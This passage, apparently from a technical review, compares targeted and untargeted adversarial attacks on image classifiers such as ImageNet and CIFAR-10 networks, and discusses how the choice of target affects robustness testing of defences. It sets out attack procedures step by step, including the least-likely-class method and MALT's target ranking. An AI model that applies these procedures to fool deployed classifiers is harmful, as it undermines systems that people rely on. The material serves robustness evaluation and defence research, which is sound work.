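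Carlini and Wagner claim that an attacker can give an ImageNet picture any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages support this only for the easiest target, where the L∞ distance is 0.004, or about one grey level. For harder targets the distances are 0.006 and 0.01, or about 1.5 and 2.6 grey levels.

### Weaker attacks widen the gap

For comparison, Carlini and Wagner ran the one-step fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. They searched for the smallest ε at which each attack worked, so a failure means that no ε they tried was enough. On ImageNet, the one-step attack succeeded on 100 per cent of pictures with the easiest target, 2 per cent with a random one and none with the hardest. The iterative attack succeeded on 100, 99 and 98 per cent. Testing with the one-step attack alone would therefore greatly overstate how well ImageNet classifiers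 resist chosen labels.

Even where the iterative attack succeeded, it made the gap between the easiest and hardest targets look too large. Both that attack and Carlini and Wagner's needed an L∞ change of 0.004 for the easiest target, but for the hardest, the iterative attack needed 0.03 and Carlini and Wagner's needed 0.01.

A likely reason for the one-step failures is that another class, such as "basset hound", gets the highest score as the attack changes the picture toward "fire engine". An attack that computes its gradient only once, at the original picture, cannot adjust to lower that class's score when this happens.

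Much of the "100 per cent" for the easiest target could come from luck, because the attack had many targets to try. In a test by Chen and colleagues with nine targets per picture, the one-step attack reached a random target on 3 per cent of ImageNet pictures and at least one of the nine on 19 per cent. Nine independent chances of 3 per cent would give 24 per cent, and 100 independent chances of 2 per cent would give 87 per cent.

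The formula the attacker optimises can matter as much as the number of steps. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions, including two that differ only in that one uses logits and the other probabilities. The logit version reached every target. The probability version reached the easiest target on 80 to 83 per cent of pictures, a random one on 44 to 74 per cent and the hardest on 18 to 53 per cent, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within range.

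The gap between easy and hard targets also depends on computing time. In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (2020), Zhang and Wu ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, trying nine values of the constant c with either 30 or 1,000 steps for each. With 30 steps, the mean L2 distance was 0.78 for the easiest target and 1.99 for the hardest. With 1,000 steps, it was 0.41 and 0.64, so the ratio fell from 2.6 to 1.6. Both ratios are low partly because the easiest and hardest targets came from only a few random ones per picture, apparently five.

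On the same network, the one-step attack greatly overstates how hard it is to reach a chosen label. Zhang and Wu found that it produced some wrong label on 81 per cent of pictures but a randomly chosen one on fewer than 1 per cent. An iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, produced the randomly chosen label on practically every picture in ten steps.

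### The least-likely-class method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, wanted "more interesting mistakes" than one breed of sled dog for another, such as a dog that the network takes for an aeroplane. They reasoned that the least-likely class usually looks nothing like the true one, and made it the target. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the network once on the original picture to find the least-likely class, which becomes the target.
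2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the target's probability with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move every value by one grey level in the direction that raises the target's probability.
4. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same target.

The number of repetitions is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, or 20 when ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues chose this rule by judgement, so that pixels could reach the edge of the budget without too much computation. Their untargeted "basic iterative" method differs only in that it lowers the probability of the true class instead of aiming for a target class.

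At ε = 16, Inception v3 still gave the correct label to 29 of 102 pictures (28.4 per cent) after the basic iterative method, and to 1 of 102 (1.0 per cent) after the least-likely-class method. Each condition used its own random sample of 102 pictures. At ε = 8, the figures were 26.5 per cent and zero. At smaller values of ε, the difference between the two methods was too small to detect with samples of this size.

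Kurakin and colleagues drew these samples mainly to test whether adversarial pictures survive printing and photographing, but they also ran the digital attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. There too, the least-likely-class method made the network mislabel most pictures at fairly small budgets, while the basic method stopped improving once ε reached about 48. All these figures measure how often the network missed the true label, not how often it output the least-likely class.

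Getting some wrong label is never harder than getting a particular one, so the untargeted search must have gone wrong. Kurakin and colleagues report the pattern but don't explain it.

One possible cause is rounding error in the gradient. The gradient of the untargeted loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. When p is close to 1, this factor is close to zero, and rounding errors can obscure the direction in which the attack should move. The gradient towards the least-likely class does not have this problem at the start. Raising ε would not correct a bad starting direction, which fits the lack of improvement at high ε. This explanation is a conjecture, and rounding would matter only if the network were extremely confident.

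Later untargeted attacks did not have this trouble. In Zhang and Wu's experiments, ten steps of untargeted projected gradient descent fooled ResNet-50 on every picture.

### Which digits are hard to reach

The difficulty of a targeted attack varies widely between pairs of classes, which an average over targets doesn't show. Papernot and colleagues measured this variation in 2015 with an L0 attack on MNIST. At each step, their attack finds the two pixels that, if brightened, would most raise the target's score while lowering the sum of the other scores, and turns both fully white. They let it change up to 14.5 per cent of the 784 pixels and tried all nine wrong targets on each of 30,000 digits. The attack reached the target in 97.1 per cent of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average.

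Across the test set, the digits 0, 2 and 8 were hard to start from, and 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. For source-target pairs with a low success rate, the successful attacks also had to change more pixels.

To rank the digit pairs, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack under nine limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3 to 38.3 per cent, and recorded the success rate and the average number of changed pixels at each. Their hardness measure is the area under the curve of changed pixels against success rate. They also propose a measure that a defender can compute without running the attack, called the adversarial distance. It is the proportion of pixels (or pairs of pixels) that would not help the attacker at the first step. Averaged over 1,000 digits, it ranked the digit pairs similarly.

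Papernot and colleagues followed the class probabilities during the attack to explain why some pairs of original and target digits were harder than others. In hard pairs, the attack had to change more pixels before the digit left its original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same effort in every pair. They connect this difference to the network's greater confidence in some digits than in others.

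That explanation covers the starting digits better than the targets, since the network's confidence in an 8 is the same whether the attacker wants a 1 or a 9. A simpler explanation is that this attack can only brighten pixels, which adds ink because MNIST digits are white strokes on black. The digits that are easy to start from but hard to reach, 1 and 7, have the fewest strokes. Turning an 8 into a 1 would normally mean erasing strokes, which this attack can't do.

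Carlini and Wagner's experiments with blank pictures fit this reading. Before any attack, their network labelled an entirely black picture "1" and an entirely white one "8", so an attack that only brightens pixels moves away from "1" with every step. Papernot and colleagues tested the reverse attack, which only darkens pixels, on a smaller set. It succeeded in 64.7 per cent of attempts, and they suggest that darkening pixels leaves the network with less information to base any answer on.

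A different pair of digits was hard for attacks that can both brighten and darken pixels. Carlini and Wagner attacked one image of each digit, with every other digit as a target. Turning the 7 into a 6 was the worst case under L∞ and one of the few in which the change was visible under L2. Papernot and colleagues had found 7 an easy digit to start from. One image per digit is weak evidence, but it suggests that the hard pairs depend on both the attack and the network, so a list of them may not hold for another attack on the same classes.

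A targeted attack usually alters a digit visibly but leaves it readable. Papernot and colleagues showed digits to people recruited online, who correctly named 95.3 per cent of the unaltered ones, about 90 per cent of those with up to 14.29 per cent of their pixels changed, and 71 per cent of those with more changed.

### The price of a margin

All the distances so far are for pictures that only just get the wrong label. Chen and colleagues give the most detailed figures for what a larger κ adds, on MNIST, with their elastic-net attack. It keeps the Carlini-Wagner loss and adds a penalty on the L1 distance, so that it minimises

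c · f(x′) + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²,

where f is the target's deficit with its floor at −κ. After each step, the attack resets any pixel that is within β of its original value and moves every other changed pixel back by β. With β = 0 it is the Carlini-Wagner attack again, and at β = 0.001, the value used here, its L2 distances are close to those of that attack.

Chen and colleagues varied κ from 0 to 60 to study transfer to a second network, and their averages apparently include only the examples that fooled both networks. Their rows for small κ are useless for measuring what a white-box attack requires, because almost nothing transferred at κ = 0 and the few examples that did were atypical. So the first row of the table below comes from a separate experiment that includes every successful example. The percentages in the other rows show how much of the sample each average includes.

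| κ | Easiest target, mean L2 | Random target, mean L2 | Hardest target, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 (100%) | 2.00 (100%) | 2.58 (100%) |
| 40 | 3.25 (100%) | 4.81 (95%) | 6.98 (71%) |
| 50 | 3.84 (100%) | 5.76 (99%) | 8.85 (87%) |

Requiring a margin of 50 logits multiplied the change needed by 2.7 for the easiest target, 2.9 for a random one and 3.4 for the hardest. The ratio of hardest to easiest therefore rose from 1.8 to 2.3, whereas in the four-logit model a required margin had reduced that ratio. On this network, aiming for a particular label did not reduce the extra change needed to make the error confident.

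Each further logit also required a larger increase in distance than the one before. For the easiest target, going from κ = 35 to 40 added 0.24 to the distance, and going from 55 to 60 added 0.37. The limits on pixel values probably play a part. At κ = 50 with a random target, the most altered pixel had changed by an average of 98 per cent of the range from black to white, which left almost no room to change it further. At κ = 60, the attack produced an example that fooled both networks for only 13 per cent of the hardest targets, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the optimiser often fails to reach such a large margin.

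These margins are extreme. If the logits were as large as those Carlini and Wagner measured on their ordinary network, no normal digit comes close to a lead of 50. The figures also don't carry over to photographs, where the attacker has hundreds of times as many values to adjust.

On ImageNet, Mackowiak and colleagues compared attacks with κ = 0.01, κ = 1 and no upper limit on the margin, using ResNet-50 and several generative classifiers. A generative classifier estimates how probable the picture would be under each class and chooses the class with the highest value. Greater confidence in the wrong class again required a larger change to the picture. A standard attack had to change the picture roughly twice as much to fool the generative classifiers as to fool ResNet-50, so on this evidence the type of model can matter as much as a moderate change of goal.

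### Several labels in a fixed order

Some systems use more than the top label. A photo search might show five suggestions, and an attacker who changed only the first would leave the right answer on the screen. Zhang and Wu found that the Carlini-Wagner attack usually leaves the true label among the top five. With 1,000 steps per value of c, the attack always produced the target label, but the true label stayed in the top five for 87 per cent of pictures, compared with 50.5 per cent when the attack had only 30 steps. The better the attack is at finding the smallest change, the closer the true label stays to the top, because pushing it further down would take a larger change than the attack needs. Untargeted projected gradient descent, which uses a much larger change, left the true label in the top five for only 6.7 per cent of pictures after ten steps.

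The ordered top-k attack has a stricter goal. The attacker names k wrong labels, t₁ to t_k, and succeeds only if these have the k highest scores in that order. For k = 1 this is an ordinary targeted attack.

Zhang and Wu built two attacks for this goal. One extends the Carlini-Wagner loss. For each i from 1 to k, it compares the lowest score among the first i targets with the highest score among all other labels, and adds a penalty if the second score is higher. If the targets are "fire engine" first and "fox" second, "fire engine" must score higher than every other label, and both must score higher than all the remaining labels.

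Their other attack, adversarial distillation, starts by setting the probability that the network should give each label. The first target gets a logit of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4 and so on. All other labels get logits of at most 1, with slightly higher values for those whose names are close in meaning to the targets. The attack then changes the picture to bring the network's output close to these probabilities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. As before, it also keeps the change small.

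They tried both on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, with random targets and 1,000 steps for each value of c.

| Labels fixed | Extended Carlini-Wagner: success, mean L2 | Adversarial distillation: success, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0.52 | 100%, 0.47 |
| 2 | 100%, 0.91 | 100%, 0.70 |
| 5 | 100%, 2.16 | 100%, 1.35 |
| 10 | 64.5%, 5.99 | 98.4%, 3.45 |

With the better attack, forcing ten labels in order took about seven times as much change as forcing one. That is still only 2.3 grey levels per value when spread evenly over the picture. The extended Carlini-Wagner attack's failures at ten labels were partly due to the network, since the same attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on DenseNet-121. With 30 steps instead of 1,000, both attacks forced ten labels on a handful of pictures at most. For 20 or more labels, both largely failed even with 1,000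 steps.

An ordered list also limits how confident the network can be in any one label. In adversarial distillation, each target is only 0.3 logits ahead of the next, which makes it 1.35 times as probable. With ten targets, the first can have a probability of at most 27 per cent. An attacker could ask for wider steps, but the perturbation would have to produce those larger gaps while still keeping the tenth label above the other 990.

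Zhang and Wu also varied which five labels they targeted, which gives the most direct comparison between the least likely labels and random ones. The last row of the table shows the hardest of the few random sets they tried for each picture.

| Five target labels | Extended Carlini-Wagner, mean L2 | Adversarial distillation, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring wrong labels | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Closest in meaning to the true label | 1.43 | 1.05 |
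| Random | 2.16 | 1.35 |
| Furthest in meaning from the true label | 2.15 | 1.39 |
| Lowest-scoring | 2.25 | 1.47 |
| Hardest of the random sets | 2.77 | 1.68 |

Reaching the lowest-scoring labels took only 4 to 9 per cent more change to the picture than reaching random ones, and less than reaching the hardest of a few random sets. With 1,000 classes, most labels are very unlike the true one, so a random label is nearly as remote as the least likely one. The difference was much larger when the attacker had little computing time. With 30 steps, the extended Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 29 per cent of pictures with random labels and 13 per cent with the lowest-scoring ones.

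These figures also bear on the doubtful column heading in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, where the "least likely" target needed 2.3 times the change of a random one. I would expect a difference that large if the target were the hardest of 100 classes, and it is much larger than the difference for the lowest-scoring labels on ResNet-50. The comparison is not conclusive, because the networks differ and Zhang and Wu targeted five labels at once.

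## Choosing targets when testing a defended model

Someone who tests a defence usually wants to know whether an attacker could cause any error. The test measures robust accuracy, the percentage of test pictures that the model labels correctly both without an attack and under every attack tried. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so the measured figure can be too high but not too low, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is.

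When any wrong label counts as a failure, testers usually find more errors by running several targeted attacks on each picture than by running an untargeted attack. The target only guides the search, so if a run aimed at "fire engine" ends at "basset hound", the tester has found an error and can stop.

Most of the defended models below went through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly.

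### How a single untargeted run gets stuck

Suppose the input is a single number, which the attacker may raise or lower by up to 1. At the original input, "basset hound" and "fox" both score 1 point below the correct label, "beagle". Raising the input by 1 leaves "basset hound" still 0.5 points behind "beagle", while lowering it by 1 puts "fox" 0.5 points ahead. An untargeted attack changes the input to raise the score of whichever wrong class is highest at the current point. If it starts at a random point above the original input, it pursues "basset hound" up to the limit and fails. If it starts below, it pursues "fox" and succeeds. One random start therefore succeeds half the time and two succeed 75 per cent of the time, while running one targeted attack for each wrong class always succeeds.

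Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use an example of this shape to motivate their MultiTargeted attack. For each wrong class t in turn, the attack maximises

Z_t − Z_y,

the target's logit minus the correct one. It ignores all other classes, since it doesn't matter if a third class overtakes both. When the logits are linear functions of the input, each of these differences is linear too, so a search that keeps going uphill reaches the highest point within the budget. The untargeted formula takes the largest of the differences at every point, which can produce several separate peaks. Gowal and colleagues prove that, for linear logits and any convex budget (L2 and L∞ budgets are convex), one run per wrong class finds the best attack there is.

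They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and gave an untargeted attack two random starts on each. Where an error was possible, the attack found one 96.2 per cent of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.4 per cent of the time when just one was. A good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach, so an untargeted attack is least reliable on the best-defended models.

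Real networks are not linear, although adversarially trained ones are often nearly linear around their training pictures. Gowal and colleagues compared an untargeted attack with MultiTargeted on such networks, giving both the same number of gradient steps. On a CIFAR-10 network trained by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.51 per cent under the untargeted attack and 44.05 per cent under MultiTargeted. On a second CIFAR-10 network, it was 53.70 and 53.07 per cent. These gaps are small, but the untargeted attack already had 180 random starts per picture, and adding more barely helped it.

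On MNIST the untargeted attack did slightly better, reducing the model's accuracy to 88.21 per cent, compared with 88.43 per cent for the targeted attack. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST network's logits, which vary irregularly around each image. Even a run aimed at a single class can therefore get stuck, so trying many starting points matters more than trying many classes.

### The DLR loss and AutoAttack

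A poor choice of loss can weaken an attack more than a poor choice of target. Many untargeted attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When p_y is close to 1, the gradient of this loss is tiny and may be rounded to zero, which is the suspected fault in Kurakin and colleagues' untargeted method of 2016. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated the effect on a defended CIFAR-10 network, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made the attack work far better.

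The margin avoids the softmax, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein therefore propose the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss, which divides one logit difference by another:

DLR = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎),

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the earlier four-class model, with beagle at 5, basset hound at 4, fox at 2 and fire engine at 0, the loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = −1/3. Multiplying all four logits by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves it at −1/3. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and turns positive once another class overtakes.

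The targeted form puts the chosen class in the numerator and changes the denominator:

Targeted DLR = −(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z₍₁₎ − (Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎)/2).

The new denominator is needed because the old one fails when the target is in third place. With "fox" as the target, the numerator and the old denominator would both be 5 − 2, so as long as the ranking held, the loss would stay at −1 however the attacker changed the picture. With the average of the third and fourth logits in the denominator, the loss is −3/4 and has a gradient the attacker can use. The formula needs at least four classes, so it can't be used on a two-class malware detector.

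Croce and Hein combined the DLR loss with Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Across 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.0 per cent with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5 per cent with the margin loss and 48.5 per cent with DLR. They then built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence.

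| Part of AutoAttack | Goal of each run | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted, one run | Follows gradients within a fixed budget |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Nine targets, one run each | Follows gradients within a fixed budget |
| FAB | Nine targets, one run each | Looks for the smallest change that alters the label |
| Square Attack | Untargeted, one run | Tries random changes and uses only the scores |

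The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so every wrong class is a target. A picture counts as a failure of the defence if any of the four attacks changes its label. The targeted version of FAB also saves computation, because it considers only the boundary between the correct class and the target. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class at each step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes.

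Croce and Hein justified the targeted versions by comparing them with untargeted ones on defended models. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons, with a median difference of 2.5 percentage points. Targeted FAB gave a lower robust accuracy in 29 of 32 comparisons, an equal one in two and a higher one in one. The table shows robust accuracy for five of the networks when attacked by Auto-PGD with the DLR loss under L∞ budgets.

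| Defended network | Budget ε | Untargeted, 5 random starts | 9 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues | 8/255 | 46.0% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Kim and Wang | 8/255 | 48.4% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues | 8/255 | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 4/255 | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| MNIST, Madry and colleagues | 0.3 | 89.8% | 90.6% |

Nine targeted runs take more computation than five untargeted ones, which may explain part of the difference. Gowal and colleagues made a fairer comparison in this respect and found smaller gaps, although they tested only a few networks. On MNIST, the untargeted Auto-PGD did better on six of nine networks and worse on two, consistent with Gowal and colleagues' result. Croce and Hein kept the targeted versions anyway because Square Attack beat both on MNIST.

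The full AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Not all of this difference is due to the targets. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5 per cent accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and none under the nine targeted runs, but an untargeted run with the DLR loss had already reduced it to 0.5 per cent, so nearly all of the drop came from changing the loss. On Kim and Wang's network, where both columns of the table use DLR, accuracy fell by 12.5 points when separate targets replaced random starts.

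*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that no single loss was reliable on every model. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss partway through a run lowered average robust accuracy by 1.05 points, and switching to DLR lowered it by 1.39 points.

### Which classes to aim at

Untargeted attacks on defended networks push images into a small number of classes. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks using Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss. On average, the attack caused 243 of the 1,000 dogs in the test set to be labelled as cats and 2 as cars. Five pairs of classes, such as cat and dog or plane and ship, accounted for 39 per cent of all errors, though they make up 10 of the 90 possible label changes.

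This pattern does not prove that the attack missed anything, because "cat" may be the nearest wrong class for most dogs. Schwinn and colleagues argue that the pattern does limit the attack. They designed a loss called Jitter, which adds random noise to the network's outputs at each step so that the search tries other directions. Attacks using Jitter found more errors than attacks using cross-entropy, the margin or DLR on all 19 networks, typically by about half a point and once by 13.8 points. The noise may not explain all of this gain, because Jitter also rescales the logits. On the one network where they separated the two effects, rescaling lowered accuracy by 34 points and the noise by about 11.

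Aiming at each class separately seems to work better still, though it takes more computation. On most networks tested in both studies, Croce and Hein's nine targeted runs reduced accuracy further than Jitter did. For a network by Ding and colleagues, accuracy was 41.7 per cent under the targeted runs and 47.9 per cent under Jitter.

On a model with 1,000 classes, an attack that tries nine targets leaves 990 wrong classes untried, and the nine highest-scoring wrong classes are not always the nearest to the input. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed although an adversarial example existed within the perturbation budget. The reachable classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

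MALT, their method, therefore ranks classes by estimated distance:

1. Take the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes.
2. For each one, divide its logit gap to the correct class by the length of that gap's gradient. This is the pairwise L2 distance for linear logits.
3. Run a targeted Auto-PGD attack with the DLR loss on the nine classes with the smallest results, and stop at the first success.

DeepFool uses the same ratio but recomputes it at every step, whereas MALT computes it only once, at the original image. A single computation is enough only if the gradients don't change much between the original image and the adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues prove this for two-layer networks under restrictive assumptions, including that all training data lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. They also measured the gradients of two large defended networks and found that small steps in random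 directions hardly changed them. Steps in an adversarial direction changed them more because small deviations added up. Even so, in the examples they plotted, the logits stayed close to a linear approximation.

MALT broke every picture that AutoAttack broke, plus a few more. It lowered measured robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points further on four CIFAR-100 networks and by 0.02 to 0.06 points on five ImageNet networks, which is one to three of the 5,000 ImageNet test pictures. Considering all 1,000 classes instead of 100 in the first step made no further difference on the one network where this was tried.

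The larger benefit is speed. MALT ran about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet, mostly because it leaves out the other attacks. In the worst case, AutoAttack needs 9,727 passes through the network for one picture, including 5,000 for Square Attack and 2,727 for FAB, while MALT needs 1,900. Melamed and colleagues conclude that the other attacks are unnecessary when the targets are well chosen. They tested nine networks from the top of RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, but not defences that hide or distort gradients, which were the reason for including Square Attack. One such CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests kept 32.3 per cent accuracy under the targeted Auto-PGD runs and 20.4 per cent under Square Attack.

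### "Stronger" attacks and "weaker" defences

Papers contradict one another on whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) reports that Carlini and Wagner call targeted attacks stronger, but that Kurakin and others, in a 2018 report on a competition, found even worst-case targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones. Lindqvist's own experiments led her to agree with the 2018 report. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, for example, an untargeted attack by projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 10.9 per cent, while the same attack with random targets reduced it to 44.9 per cent.

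Some of her figures are unreliable. Her targeted Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 lowered the same network's accuracy only from 84.3 to 84.0 per cent, and with κ = 40 accuracy rose to 85.7 per cent. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner had reached every random target on their own undefended CIFAR-10 network with very small changes, so a fault in her set-up is a likelier explanation than a general weakness of targeted attacks.

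The contradiction arises because "stronger" can describe either what a result demonstrates or how much an attack lowers accuracy. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) uses the first sense. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so an attacker who can produce a chosen label has shown more than one who can produce only some wrong label, and a defender who can prevent only chosen labels has shown less than one who can prevent every wrong label. For the same reason, an untargeted attack that searches well lowers accuracy at least as much as a targeted one within the same budget, which is the comparison Lindqvist made.

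Part of the confusion comes from reporting two different numbers for a targeted attack. Accuracy is the percentage of pictures that keep the correct label, and success is the percentage that get the target label. They need not add up to 100, because some pictures may get a wrong label other than the target. If accuracy is 40 per cent and targeted success is 5 per cent, the defence has prevented the target label on most pictures, but the model is still wrong on 60 per cent of all pictures.

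### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a defence for ImageNet classifiers whose main test used only targeted attacks. The method adds to adversarial training a penalty for any difference between the logits of a picture and those of its adversarial version. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give both pictures the same label, and the penalty also pushes it to give them similar scores for all the other classes.

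At an L∞ budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9 per cent accuracy for their defence, compared with 3.9 per cent for adversarial training without the penalty and 0.7 per cent for an undefended network. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across a set of attacks that targeted either a random class or the least likely class and ran for at most ten steps. They also used targeted attacks to generate the training examples. They cited advice from Athalye and colleagues that accuracy under targeted attack is a more meaningful measure on ImageNet, because an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse two similar dog breeds.

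Engstrom and colleagues attacked the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Increasing the steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably, so Engstrom and colleagues wrote their own attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

| Test at ε = 16/255 | Goal | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues, up to 10 steps | Random or least-likely target | 27.9% | not reported |
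| Engstrom and colleagues, up to 1,000 steps | Random target | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, up to 1,000 steps | Any wrong label | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The first row may describe different networks from the other two. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released models but said in private correspondence that the figures in their paper came from unreleased ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the unreleased models would have performed.

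The defence in the released models failed even at the easier task of preventing a chosen label. The original test probably missed this mainly because its attacks stopped too soon. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test pictures and found it bumpier than for an ordinary network, so gradient descent still reached the target but took longer. The choice of goal is a separate weakness of the original claim, because the 27.9 per cent figure, even if it had held up, would not have measured how often an attacker could cause some other error.

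Engstrom and colleagues accept the advice to attack ImageNet models with chosen target labels, but they don't think it applies to generating training examples or to showing that a defence works. That distinction is sound, because a defender cannot assume that attackers who accept any wrong label will only make the model confuse similar dog breeds. A tester who doesn't care about confusions between breeds could merge the dog classes into one and then look for any remaining error.

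Testing with random targets can also change which of two defences looks better. Gowal and colleagues tested two defended ImageNet networks by Xie and colleagues, one of which had extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal signals. Xie and colleagues had found that network more robust under attacks with random targets, and it also did better under a standard untargeted attack. Under MultiTargeted, which counts any error, the two networks were about equal. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers reduced the number of wrong classes an attack could reach, which would make a single untargeted run more likely to miss them.

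### One-step training and label leaking

Researchers also used target classes in early adversarial training to keep the correct label out of the attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing half the images in each batch of 32 with adversarial versions. They used one-step attacks to save time. When they generated the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method in both training and testing, the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones.

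| Attack used in training and testing | Clean pictures | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (uses the true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least-likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute the direction in which to change each pixel. Because the method takes only one step, the change is simple and predictable, and the network can learn to recognise which label produced it. An attacked picture of a beagle then contains a faint pattern that the network can use to identify the label "beagle". The higher accuracy doesn't show that the network is robust, because the pattern is missing from clean pictures and from attacks that don't use the true label.

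A step towards the least-likely class needs only the network's own output, so it cannot reveal the true label in this way. After training on such examples, a network had 73.9 per cent accuracy against the same attack at ε = 16, compared with 29.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean pictures was less than a percentage point lower.

How unlikely the target label was seems to have mattered little. In a comparison of shorter training runs, a network trained with random targets had 72.5 per cent accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16, and one trained with least-likely targets had 72.2 per cent. But leaving out the true label was not enough by itself. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on untargeted examples made with its predicted label instead of the true one, and it reached only 40.0 per cent, little better than the 36.7 per cent of a network without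 adversarial training.

This robustness held only against one-step attacks. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5 per cent of pictures correctly, and an ordinary network 0.7 per cent. Against the untargeted iterative attack, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 23.2 per cent compared with 25.9. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit.

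Madry and colleagues made multi-step training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2017. Their method starts each attack at a random point within the budget and then takes several gradient steps. Each step requires another backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly ten times as much computation. Kannan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, using 53 machines for about six days, but reached only the 3.9 per cent mentioned above, at the large budget of 16/255.

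Later networks kept much more accuracy under attack at smaller perturbation budgets. Croce and Hein found in 2020 that the most robust defences in their tests were variations on Madry and colleagues' training method. The ImageNet network they tested kept 27.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. In 2024, Melamed and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks with MALT at the same budget, and the best kept 59.8 per cent.

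## Attacks that can only query the model

When an attacker can only submit images and read the model's answers, each query takes time and often money, so attacks are judged by the number of queries they need as well as the size of the change. In published tests on ImageNet, getting the model to output a randomly chosen label took roughly 5 to 26 times as many queries as getting it to output any wrong label, though the tests rarely set the same limits for both goals.

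### What the model returns

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) classifies attacks by what the attacker can observe. Score-based attacks use the model's class probabilities or logits, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label.

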